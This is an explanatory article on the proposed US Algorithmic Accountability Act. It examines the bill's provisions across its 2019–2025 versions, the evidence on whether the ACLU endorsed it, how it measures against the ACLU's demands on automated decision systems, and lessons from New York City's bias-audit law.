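# The ACLU and the Algorithmic Accountability Act

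## What would the Algorithmic Accountability Act require?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a proposed US federal law about software that companies use to make decisions about people's jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. It would make large companies study how that software performs, try to reduce the harms they find, and report part of the results to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules and enforce them. Three Democrats lead the bill: Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York. They introduced it in April 2019 and again in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but Congress has never passed it.

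The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, is a national organisation that litigates and lobbies to defend civil rights and civil liberties. It does not appear on the sponsors' published lists of the bill's endorsers, although people often count it among the bill's supporters.

### The sponsors' case

An automated decision system is software, or another computational process, whose output someone uses to make or inform a decision about a person. Examples include a score that ranks job applicants and a formula that sets the interest rate on a loan. When Wyden (2019) introduced the first bill in the Senate, he argued that these systems can carry human bias forward, because people design the calculations and collect the data behind them, and that the systems can also develop biases of their own. He added that the sponsors wanted companies to examine the technology closely, but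 did not want to stop them from adopting it.

*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, gives two examples of what can go wrong with automated systems. One system, which *Wired* had reported on, denied patients pain medication because it counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. In the other example, a lawsuit alleges that a tenant-screening system disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic renters because it relied on credit history and ignored housing vouchers, the federal subsidies that help low-income tenants pay rent.

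The pet prescriptions are a data error that could harm anyone with a sick pet. The tenant score complaint is about disparate impact, which means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule or tool that is neutral on its face, even if nobody intended it. Wyden's office says companies could have mitigated both harms by assessing their systems properly. That seems likely for the prescriptions, because a data check should have caught the error. It is less certain for the tenant score, because a company might find the disparity and still decide to use credit history.

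Much of the sponsors' case concerns algorithmic decisions that people cannot see. In *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), an announcement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Booker recalled that estate agents had steered Black couples, including Booker's parents, away from certain New Jersey neighbourhoods in 1969. The family found out and fought it with help from local advocates and federal law. People cannot fight similar treatment by an algorithm if they never learn which houses it kept from them. Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office (2025) made a related point about companies that let AI systems make the final decision in the most sensitive parts of people's lives. The sponsors chose a remedy that relies mostly on information, and the 2023 summary presents this as an advantage over proposals for new agencies, licensing regimes or broad new categories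 of liability.

### How the 2025 text works

The latest Senate text, the U.S. Congress's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would give the FTC two years from enactment to issue rules, which would take effect two years after that. Companies could therefore have up to four years after enactment before they had to comply.

The duties fall on a "covered entity", a company large enough to meet one of the bill's size tests. The tests differ for companies that use the software and companies that supply it:

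- A company that uses an automated decision system in a critical decision is covered if it averages more than $50 million a year in gross receipts over three years, or has an equity value above $250 million. It is also covered, whatever its size, if it uses identifying information about more than 1 million consumers, households or devices to develop or run such systems. Companies under the control of a business that meets these tests count too.
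- A supplier needs only $5 million in average receipts, or $25 million in equity value, provided that it expects a covered user to put its system into a critical decision.

The dollar thresholds rise with inflation, and a company that falls below them must still comply for three years. The bill applies only within the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks, airlines and government agencies. It could therefore cover a mortgage company's lending software but not a bank's.

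A critical decision is one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on someone's access to, or the cost, terms or availability of, education and vocational training, employment, essential utilities and transport, family planning, financial services, health care, housing, or legal services. The FTC could add comparable categories by rule. Criminal justice is not on the list, although Wyden, in his 2019 speech, mentioned algorithms that help to send people to jail. The bill still covers a decision if a person gives the final approval, because it defines an automated decision system to include any computation whose result "serves as a basis for" a decision.

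In an impact assessment, the company studies its own system before deployment and for as long as the system runs. The bill requires most of this work only "to the extent possible". For a new process, the company must describe the procedure it is replacing and its known failures, and explain why the change is needed. It must document where its data came from, whether people consented to the use, and how well the data represent the population. It must also test for privacy risks, train its staff and consider whether to rule out some uses.

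The Act covers performance testing in the most detail. A company must state what it regards as success, compare test results with results in actual use, and evaluate differences in performance by race, colour, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status. It must also evaluate combinations of these characteristics where it has the information. A company that infers race from ZIP codes, for example, must document how.

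A covered entity must also evaluate how far it gives people notice, a way to opt out, an explanation and a means of appeal. This requirement is only to evaluate, so a landlord with no appeals process could satisfy it by recording that there is none.

If the company identifies a likely "material negative impact" with legal or similarly significant effects on people's lives, it must try to eliminate or mitigate that impact in a timely manner. The text mentions withdrawing the system as one option but does not require it. The company must record its reasons for leaving any harm in place, including the non-discriminatory, compelling interest that justifies the harm and why no other means would serve that interest. It must also record any part of the assessment that proved infeasible. Acceptable reasons include missing information from a supplier and demographic data too sensitive to collect.

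The company would have to keep the full assessment for three years beyond the system's life. It would send the FTC a shorter summary report before deploying a new system and every year after that. The summary would cover the system's purpose, the testing methods and results, any differences between groups, the sources of data, the likely harms and the steps taken against them. It need not include two revealing parts of the full assessment, the company's reasons for leaving a harm unmitigated and the outside recommendations it turned down. The FTC would keep its powers under other laws, so it could presumably still demand the full assessment in an investigation.

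The public would see less than the FTC. The FTC would publish an annual report of anonymised trends and run a searchable online repository, updated every quarter. Each entry would name the company and the critical decision, list any publicly stated prohibited uses, and link to any page on contesting a decision or opting out. Where possible, it would also give the data sources and the type of performance measures. The text does not list test results or identified harms among the items to be published.

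### Enforcement, and four things the text does not do

The FTC would treat a violation like a breach of its existing rules on unfair or deceptive practices, with the same penalties. State attorneys general and other state-authorised officials could also sue on behalf of residents. They would have to notify the FTC, normally in advance, and the FTC could join the case. The bill would also give the FTC a new Bureau of Technology with at least 50 staff and let it hire 25 more people for its existing enforcement division.

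The bill includes no private right of action, so individuals could not sue a company for violating it. Only the FTC and the states could enforce it.

The Act would require companies to consult people inside and outside the business "to the extent possible". One way to do so is an independent audit, an examination by outsiders who have access to the system and do not answer to its maker or user. The Act would not require such an audit, and companies could instead use participatory design or simply ask for feedback.

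The bill also would not ban discriminatory systems. A company that assessed its software, filed its reports and made a genuine attempt to reduce a racial disparity could keep using the software under the bill even if the disparity remained. Existing anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The bill would not preempt, or displace, state law. Its closing section expressly leaves state, tribal, city and local laws in place. A clause confusingly headed "Preemption of private contracts" only prevents companies from using a contract to escape their duties.

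### What changed between 2019 and 2025

The 2019 bill also relied on FTC rules and company self-assessment, but it based its requirements on how risky a system was. According to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), a system was "high-risk" if it raised privacy or security concerns, involved the personal information of a significant number of people, or systematically monitored a large public place. Companies had to describe such a system, weigh its costs and benefits, determine its risks and explain how they had minimised them. The bill also required separate assessments of information systems that held personal data, even if those systems made no decisions.

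The 2022 version of the bill based its requirements on the decision being made rather than on the system itself, so even simple software could be covered if someone used it to choose tenants. It also introduced summary reports, the public repository and new FTC staff, which the 2019 bill lacked, and made privacy testing part of a single assessment.

The U.S. Congress's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) differs little from the 2025 Senate text, with the same definitions, size tests, assessment duties, reports, repository and staffing.

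Clarke's 2025 House bill may differ from the Senate bill on one point of substance, the systems it covers. Its official title, in the U.S. Congress's record of the House *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), refers to "certain algorithms", while the Senate title refers to automated decision systems. Congress Docket's unofficial summary, *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, applies the duties to a "covered algorithm", a process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques. If the summary is right, the Senate bill would cover a simple points formula in a spreadsheet, but the House bill might not. The size tests, reports and staffing in the summary match the Senate's.

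| Version | What triggers an assessment | Regular filing with the FTC | Public repository | New FTC staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A "high-risk" system | None | None | None |
| 2022 | Use in a critical decision | Summary reports | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Use in a critical decision | Summary reports | Yes | 75 |
| 2025 | Use in a critical decision (the House bill refers to a "covered algorithm") | Summary reports | Yes | 75 |

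### A tenant-screening score under the 2025 Senate text

Suppose a company with $20 million in annual receipts sells landlords a score from 0 to 100 for each rental applicant. One customer is a landlord with $300 million in receipts, whose staff turn away most applicants who score below 60.

Both companies are covered. The landlord meets the $50 million test and uses the score in a housing decision. The vendor meets the $5 million test and knows that large landlords use its product, and the landlord must tell the vendor of its own status as a covered entity. If the vendor had only $3 million in receipts and little equity value, it would not be covered, and the landlord would have to manage the assessment without it. If all the vendor's customers were landlords too small to meet the size tests, the vendor would not be covered under the supplier test.

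The vendor must assess the score, including the data behind it, how well it works and for whom. The landlord must assess the whole rental process, including the cut-off of 60, how staff treat borderline cases and what the score replaced. Each depends on the other for information, since the vendor may not know where landlords set their cut-offs and the landlord may not know how the vendor weighs an old debt. Either can record missing information as a reason for an incomplete assessment.

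The bill requires an evaluation of "differential performance" but does not define the phrase, so the result depends heavily on what the vendor measures. A vendor that measures how well its score predicts missed rent could find the score equally accurate for Black and white applicants even if Black applicants are rejected twice as often. Under the bill's text alone, two honest companies could report the same facts quite differently. The vendor might still identify the higher rejection rate under its separate duty to identify likely harms, and the FTC's rules could settle what vendors must measure.

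Each company would file a summary report before it deploys a new system, and another every year. If both do so and the landlord rejects an applicant who scored 54, she could learn from the repository that the landlord automates part of its rental decisions, perhaps what kinds of data go into them, and where to appeal if the landlord allows appeals. The vendor would have its own entry, but the FTC would decide whether the landlord's entry identified the vendor's product. The bill would not entitle her to her score, the reason for her rejection or either company's full assessment.

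She could use the landlord's appeals process, if there is one, or complain to the FTC or her state's attorney general and hope that one of them took up the case. She could not sue the landlord or the vendor under this Act, even if neither had ever assessed the score. To sue, she would need a claim under another law, such as the Fair Housing Act, the federal ban on housing discrimination.

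## Did the ACLU endorse the bill?

The ACLU apparently did not endorse the bill. The sponsors published lists of endorsers for all four versions, and none includes the ACLU. No ACLU letter, press statement or web page endorsing any version by name has come to light either. An endorsement could still exist, because at least one of the lists is probably incomplete and a letter to a Senate office may never have been put online. But an endorsement is express public support for a named bill, so anyone who says the ACLU gave one should be able to cite the document.

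### The sponsors' lists

When Senator Ron Wyden's office announced the 2019 bill, it claimed the backing of "tech and civil rights groups" and named three. It published separate lists of supporters for the next two versions, *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), dated 3 February, and *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), dated 21 September. The names of the 2025 bill's supporters come from the House sponsor's announcement (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, 2025).

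| Version | Published endorsers |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Data for Black Lives; Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law; National Hispanic Media Coalition |
| 2022 | Access Now; Accountable Tech; AI For the People; Center for Democracy and Technology; Color of Change; Consumer Reports; Credo AI; Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); Fight for the Future; Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE); JustFix; Montreal AI Ethics Institute; National Hispanic Media Coalition; OpenMined; Open Technology Institute; Parity AI; US PIRG; and two individuals, Aerica Shimizu Banks and Brandie Nonnecke |
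| 2023 | Everyone on the 2022 list (with Parity AI under its new name, Vera) except AI For the People, Credo AI, JustFix, OpenMined and Brandie Nonnecke; and two new groups, the Anti-Defamation League and Encode Justice |
| 2025 | AI For the People; Color of Change; EPIC; and three groups new to the lists, the Consumer Federation of America, Demand Progress and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |

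The names in the 2019 announcement from Wyden's office are the weakest evidence that the ACLU did not endorse the bill. The office introduced them with the word "including", so there were probably other endorsers. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, may have been one. EPIC (2025) dates its support for the bill to 2019, but the announcement does not mention the group. The ACLU could also have backed the bill that year without being named.

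The sponsors are less likely to have left the ACLU off the 2022 list by mistake. They had time to collect names, since IEEE's American arm sent its letter of support six weeks before the list came out. The list even included a small algorithm-auditing company and two individual experts. The ACLU is far better known than most of the groups listed, and it told the Senate in 2019 that it had more than three million members, activists and supporters. If Wyden's staff had its endorsement, they would have had good reason to include it.

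The ACLU may still have talked to the sponsors. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), an announcement from Clarke's office, credits the redrafting to conversations with "dozens of experts, advocacy groups and other stakeholders" but does not name them. Commenting on a draft would not have committed the ACLU to supporting the final bill.

The same announcement includes only 16 of the 19 names on Wyden's list from four days earlier. It leaves out the Open Technology Institute, the National Hispanic Media Coalition and AI For the People, though it links to a page of supporters. Press releases can therefore understate a bill's support, and the six names for 2025 come from a press release. Consumer Reports, Access Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology appear in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2025. Their absence doesn't necessarily mean they turned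 against the bill, since Clarke's office may have shortened the list or the groups may not have renewed their support in time.

The four lists of endorsers are also not independent of one another. The 2023 list reuses a quotation in which EPIC praises "The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022", and it repeats a Consumer Reports statement word for word under a different employee's name. Wyden's staff evidently built the 2023 list from the 2022 one, so a group missing from the first was more likely to be missing from the second. The ACLU's absence from all four lists is decent evidence that it did not endorse the bill, but weaker evidence than four separate refusals would be.

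### Looking for a statement from the ACLU itself

Organisations that endorse this bill usually say so explicitly. Access Now's *Algorithmic decision-making in the U.S. needs accountability* (2022) describes the digital rights group as "proud to endorse this legislation". IEEE-USA (2021) wrote to Wyden to "offer our support" on behalf of its American members. The ACLU can be just as explicit about a bill it backs, as the ACLU of Oregon's page on the AI Civil Rights Act shows.

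The ACLU had an early opportunity to comment on the Algorithmic Accountability Act on 1 May 2019, three weeks after the sponsors introduced it. Neema Singh Guliani, then the ACLU's senior legislative counsel in Washington, testified that day at a Senate hearing on consumer privacy (Senate Commerce Committee, *Consumer Perspectives*, 2023). Guliani's opening statement touched on algorithms with a disparate impact but did not mention the bill. After the hearing, the ACLU answered one written question, from Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, who asked what resources the FTC needed to enforce existing law. Guliani's reply discussed the agency's staffing and technical expertise and did not mention the bill either. These omissions are weak evidence of the ACLU's position, because the hearing was about a general privacy law and Moran had not asked about the bill.

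The ACLU's silence about the bill in a November 2022 comment to the FTC is more telling. The FTC was considering rules on commercial surveillance and automated decisions, and the ACLU (2022) sent it 47 pages with 178 footnotes. The comment addresses many of the same issues as the bill, including discrimination by automated systems in housing, credit and hiring, and asks for independent audits. It mentions the many federal and state privacy efforts that the ACLU and its affiliates had supported, with examples from New York, Massachusetts, Washington, Maine and Illinois. It also refers several times to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a broad privacy bill then before Congress, and cites the ACLU's own letter about that bill.

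The comment does not mention the Algorithmic Accountability Act in its text or footnotes. It may have had no reason to, since it concerned powers that the FTC already had and cited state measures only as examples. Still, the sponsors had reintroduced the bill nine months earlier, and it would have ordered the FTC to write rules on assessing automated systems. If the ACLU had endorsed the bill that year, the comment would have been an obvious place to mention it.

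ProPublica's *Lobbying by American Civil Liberties Union* lists the Senate and House versions of the 2019 bill, S.1108 and H.R.2231, among the "bills mentioned" in the ACLU's lobbying. So the ACLU was following the bill and probably discussed it with someone in Congress. The entry does not give the ACLU's position, which could have been support, opposition or a request for changes.

ProPublica's list is a poor guide to what the ACLU supported. It also includes privacy bills from three Republican senators (Marco Rubio, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy) and three Democratic ones (Amy Klobuchar, Edward Markey and Catherine Cortez Masto), and the ACLU probably did not want Congress to pass all of them. A lobbyist working on privacy in 2019 would have had to keep up with the whole field, including bills the ACLU disliked.

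The ACLU might also have endorsed the bill in a coalition letter, because it often works with other civil rights groups on technology. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) lists the ACLU as one of three organisations named ahead of the other signatories, but it is about a different bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It asked the committee to postpone its work on that bill and restore civil rights protections that had been dropped from the text. No comparable letter with the ACLU's name on it has emerged for the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

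### The August 2023 article

The closest thing to support is a general remark about bills of this type. *How Artificial Intelligence Might Prevent You From Getting Hired* (Akselrod and Venzke, 2023) discusses software that employers use to find, rank and reject job applicants. Olga Akselrod was a senior staff attorney in the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, and Cody Venzke was a senior policy counsel. They worry that such tools learn from an employer's past decisions and pick up patterns unrelated to the job. They report that one résumé-screening tool associated success at work with being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

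They sort the bills before Congress and the state legislatures into three rough groups:

- **Transparency bills** would make employers tell people that AI played a part in a decision, what data went into it and how the system reached its result.
- **Impact-assessment bills** would make the organisations that use AI tools study the effects on privacy and discrimination, and look for ways to reduce the harm.
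- **Anti-discrimination bills** would add to employers' duties and fill gaps in civil rights law. Some state bills would ban particularly risky tools outright.

Akselrod and Venzke describe impact-assessment bills as "critical to forcing companies to take protective measures before deploying AI tools", but note that such bills may not create an enforcement mechanism. They regard the three approaches as complementary. One could fairly cite this passage as evidence that the ACLU likes the idea behind the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

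The article would not show that the ACLU endorsed the Act, because it never names the Act. The only federal bill it names is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, as an example of anti-discrimination language. Timing might partly explain the omission. When the article came out on 23 August 2023, the 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had lapsed with the previous Congress, and the next version was still about four weeks away. But the American Data Privacy and Protection Act had lapsed too, and the article still named it, calling it "last year's".

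The remark about enforcement also fits the Act badly, since the FTC and state attorneys general could both enforce it, although individuals could not. Akselrod and Venzke may have had weaker state bills in mind, or may have been describing the whole group loosely. Either way, they were praising a category of legislation, and readers cannot tell what they thought of the Act itself.

### Agreement, coalition membership and endorsement

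An organisation can agree with a bill's central idea without endorsing the bill. On the day the sponsors' 2022 list of supporters came out, BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, thanked the sponsors and agreed with the "core proposition" that organisations developing or using high-risk AI should have to carry out impact assessments (BSA, 2022). BSA is not on the list. Its statement went further than Akselrod and Venzke's, which was not about this bill, so if BSA's statement was not an endorsement, theirs cannot count as one by the ACLU.

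When the ACLU signs a letter about a particular bill, as it did in 2024, it takes a public position and has to answer for it. Belonging to a coalition is a different kind of commitment. If a coalition that includes the ACLU issues a statement in the coalition's name, the ACLU may have argued for the statement, gone along with it or stayed out of the discussion. Such a statement would be a reason to ask the ACLU for its view, but would not establish what that view is.

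An organisation can, however, endorse a bill without being satisfied with its text. Color of Change, a racial justice group, endorsed the 2022 bill while describing companies' audits of their own systems as only "a first step". In its statement for the 2023 list, Access Now argued for banning automated systems that are incompatible with human rights, which the bill would not do. Both groups evidently thought an imperfect bill was worth passing.

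This makes it risky to infer the ACLU's position on the bill from its general policy. The ACLU approves of impact assessments but wants stronger measures, and neither fact shows whether it would endorse this bill. An endorsement is a judgement about a particular text at a particular time. Endorsing this bill would mean accepting, at least for now, a law that lets companies assess themselves and gives individuals no right to sue. The ACLU could reasonably decide either way, and people who report an endorsement are making that decision for it.

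The bill changed a good deal between 2019 and 2022, so even if a 2019 letter of support turned up, it would show only that the ACLU had backed the earlier version.

### How the belief could have arisen

The most likely reason people count the ACLU among the bill's supporters is that the endorsers are described loosely, though this is an inference, since no particular mistake explains the belief. The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* credits the 2022 bill with "broad support from privacy and civil liberties groups". That description fits a list that includes EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, but the ACLU has "civil liberties" in its name and is the first such group many American readers think of. The reference to "civil rights groups" in the 2019 announcement could mislead people in the same way.

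The ACLU also works on technology and civil rights with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which endorsed the 2025 bill. Both were among the three organisations named at the head of the 2024 coalition letter. Someone who knows that the two groups work together could easily misremember the ACLU as having endorsed the bill too. The ACLU's support for the AI Civil Rights Act could cause similar confusion, since that bill also deals with discrimination by algorithms.

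The lobbying record could then seem to confirm the mistake. Someone who searched for the ACLU and the Algorithmic Accountability Act might well find ProPublica's page, see the bill listed under the ACLU's name, and take "bills mentioned" to mean bills supported.

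## What does the ACLU want from such a law, and would the bill provide it?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would provide some of what the ACLU wants from a law on automated decisions, but not independent auditors or a right for individuals to sue. The ACLU made these general demands in Senate testimony on consumer privacy, a comment on possible FTC rules and a letter about an executive order. It did not propose them as amendments to this bill.

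### Why the ACLU thinks existing law falls short

Federal law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The ACLU is concerned that people rarely find out that software was used to judge them, so they have little chance to use those laws. It pointed out in its 2022 comment to the FTC, *Commercial Surveillance ANPR, R111004*, that job applicants cannot choose whether an employer uses an algorithm and mostly do not know when one does. If an algorithm keeps someone from seeing a job advertisement, that person may never learn that the job exists.

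Even a rejection letter may reveal very little. The ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, cites a Connecticut housing case in which the applicant's letter gave no reason for the denial except that it was based on a company's screening report. A federal court held the screening company liable under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for wilfully failing to make it possible to request the report.

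A system can discriminate by race even if it ignores race, because other data, such as ZIP codes, can stand in for it. The ACLU's 2022 comment cites a 2019 study that found racial bias in software that recommended levels of care for patients, although the software did not use race as an input. Checking for discrimination therefore requires comparing a system's results for different groups.

The ACLU also sees a gap in who current law covers. Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, applies to employers and employment agencies, but it is unsettled how companies that sell hiring software fit those categories. The bill would place duties directly on many of these vendors.

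### The Facebook and Aon cases

In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit in which the ACLU and other civil rights organisations alleged that it discriminated by gender and age in targeting advertisements for jobs and housing. It agreed to what the ACLU called "sweeping reforms" of its ad targeting. Outside researchers had shown before the lawsuit that Facebook let advertisers target people by race or by proxies for race, Neema Singh Guliani told the Senate that May. She said the company had repeatedly failed to respond fully.

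At the time of the settlement, the federal housing department was already pursuing similar allegations about Facebook's advertisements. In 2022 the Justice Department settled its own case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the algorithmic targeting of housing advertisements. The ACLU explained that year that restricting advertisers' choices may not be enough. An advertiser can give a platform a list of people and ask it to find others like them. The platform may also decide who sees an advertisement by predicting who will respond to it.

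The second case is about tests for job applicants. The ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) accused Aon, which sells online assessments to employers, of deceptive marketing and unfair practices. It covered three products:

- **ADEPT-15** is a personality test that, the ACLU alleged, disadvantages autistic and other neurodivergent people.
- **vidAssess-AI** analyses video interviews. According to Legal Dive's account of the complaint, it looks for remarks that match the traits in ADEPT-15, and so compounds that test's bias.
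- **gridChallenge** is a game-like test of cognitive ability. Aon's own research found that Asian, Black, Hispanic and multiracial test-takers all scored lower on average than white test-takers, with the largest gap for Black test-takers.

Aon had nevertheless claimed that its assessments were "fair" and "have no adverse impact", according to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024). The ACLU asked the FTC to investigate and to stop the marketing claims that the ACLU considered deceptive. In late 2023 it had also filed charges against Aon and an employer that used its tests, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant and others in a similar position. It filed them with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

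The gap in average scores makes an unqualified claim of "no adverse impact" hard to defend without further evidence. It does not prove unlawful discrimination, which would depend on how employers used the scores and how well the test predicted job performance.

### What the ACLU has asked for

Much of Guliani's 2019 testimony on privacy also applies to automated decisions. She wanted companies to audit their data practices for bias and privacy risks, give the audits to regulators and publish them, with redactions for trade secrets if necessary. She also wanted researchers to be free to test platforms for bias, and Congress to bar companies from enforcing terms of service that interfere with that testing.

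Guliani also wanted individuals to be able to sue. A right to sue would need fixed damages for each violation, because people often cannot prove what a privacy violation cost them. One of her models was the federal law on debt collection, which allows up to $1,000 per violation. She wanted Congress to protect the right to sue from arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court.

Guliani did not think regulators could handle enforcement alone. The two FTC divisions responsible for privacy and data security had about 50 and 44 employees, and she told senators that there would be "giant enforcement gaps" even if the agency tripled in size. She wanted the FTC to be able to fine a company for its first violation. She noted that Facebook's share price had risen after the company set aside $3 billion to $5 billion for a possible FTC fine. She also opposed any federal law that would displace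 stronger state laws, though she accepted a narrow exception where a company could not obey both.

Guliani had asked for companies to audit themselves and disclose the results, but by 2022, in its FTC comment, the ACLU wanted external auditors with "real access to internal systems" and safeguards against companies gaining influence over them. It still saw some value in internal audits if the people doing them had no stake in whether the company used the system. If a tool affected someone's liberty or livelihood and the danger of bias was intolerable, the ACLU wanted the company to stop using it.

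The ACLU also argued in its comment that audit duties should not depend on how much weight a company claims to give the software's scores. Companies often defend such software by saying that it only advises and a person decides, but a recruiter who starts with the highest-ranked applicants may never open the applications at the bottom.

The 2023 letter to Harris has the fullest list of safeguards. The ACLU asked for testing before and after deployment, consultation with affected communities, notice, recourse and access to a human alternative. It also wanted companies to look for and adopt less discriminatory alternatives. An employer might find, for example, that a shorter test predicts job performance equally well and rejects fewer Black applicants.

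### How the 2025 bill compares

The table sets these demands against the Senate text published by the U.S. Congress. The ratings are the author's, not the ACLU's.

| ACLU demand | What the 2025 bill would do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Testing throughout a system's life (2022, 2023) | Require assessment before and after deployment, "to the extent possible" | Met |
| Duties that do not depend on the weight a company claims to give a score (2022) | Cover any computation that "serves as a basis for" a decision | Met |
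| First-violation fines and more FTC resources (2019) | Treat violations as breaches of an FTC rule, and fund about 75 new staff | Met, for violations of this Act |
| No displacement of stronger state laws (2019) | Leave state and local laws in place | Met |
| Audit results for regulators and the public (2019, 2022) | Send a summary to the FTC and publish limited details without test results | Partly met |
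| Consultation with affected communities (2022, 2023) | Require consultation "to the extent possible" | Partly met |
| Less discriminatory alternatives (2022, 2023) | Require a company that leaves a harm in place to record why other means would not work | Partly met |
| Withdrawal of harmful tools (2022, 2023) | Require an attempt to reduce serious harms, with withdrawal as one option | Partly met |
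| Notice and recourse (2022, 2023) | Require companies to evaluate what they offer, and publish links to any appeals page | Partly met |
| Independent external auditors (2022, 2023) | Mention independent auditing as one way to consult | Absent |
| Freedom for researchers to test platforms (2019) | Nothing | Absent |
| Private right of action with fixed damages (2019) | Leave enforcement to the FTC and the states | Absent |

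Some of these ratings are debatable. A company that has to explain why nothing else would serve its purpose will probably look for alternatives, so the bill could come close to the ACLU's demand in practice. But the rating for public results may be too high, since the bill expressly does not require companies to disclose anything in an assessment beyond the summary report.

The bill matches the ACLU's demands best on what companies must study. It falls furthest short on who may check their work.

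### Can companies be trusted to assess themselves?

The sponsors' case for starting with information is a reasonable answer to the ACLU's complaint about secrecy. The FTC cannot easily enforce the law against a system it doesn't know about. The bill's public repository is meant to show consumers where companies use automated systems and to help researchers and advocates study them. Self-assessment should also catch plain data errors, such as counting pets' prescriptions as their owners'.

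The law professors Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst argued in the *New York Times* in 2019 that the bill was a good start but perhaps too weak. The sponsors have since added summary reports and the repository, but companies would still examine their own systems.

Self-assessment is least reliable when a company would lose money by acting on its findings. The ACLU called it "unrealistic" to expect companies to decide through voluntary audits whether to give up a tool they had invested in. The bill would make assessments mandatory, so this criticism applies only in part, but the company would still choose much of the evidence and decide whether to keep the system.

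Aon's tests show the value and limits of self-assessment. Aon had measured racial gaps in gridChallenge scores but, if the ACLU is right, kept marketing its assessments as free of adverse impact. Under the bill, a vendor in Aon's position would probably have to report such differences to the FTC, which could compare the report with the vendor's advertising. That would be an improvement if the FTC read the report and acted on it.

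### Evidence from New York City

New York City has tried a version of what the ACLU wants. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The audits compare how often a tool favours people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. For tools that give scores, the audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

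Few employers have published audits. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted neither is exempt or ignoring the law.

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found serious problems with them. Two of the six authors worked for the ACLU, which has an interest in showing that weak audit laws fail, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results. The study found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, though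 the law would not necessarily cover all of it.

Fifty-three percent of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The law does not require employers to act on such a result.

Missing data made even the better results hard to trust, since 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. For example, a tool might select 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, while another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 40 out of 150 (27%) to 90 out of 150 (60%), depending on how many of the 50 were selected. If the most-selected group had a rate of 50%, the reported ratio of 0.8 between the two groups' rates could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2.

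When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits provided little information about how employers used the tools. The law lets employers pool their data, so a company can rely on an audit that includes no data from its applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random-number generator. The median was also a poor substitute for the cut-off scores that employers set. An ACLU of Florida page calls the audits "incomplete evaluations of bias and discrimination".

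Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed.

The city also did little to enforce the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department struggled to identify violations, especially when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit (summary reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

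Enforcement may improve. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warned employers to expect more investigations and penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

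New York's experience suggests that independent audits alone are not enough. The federal bill would avoid some of the city's mistakes. It defines the systems it covers more broadly, and it would require companies to examine how a system performs in use, consider disability and age as well as race and sex, and try to reduce serious harms. Companies would also file with a central regulator, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

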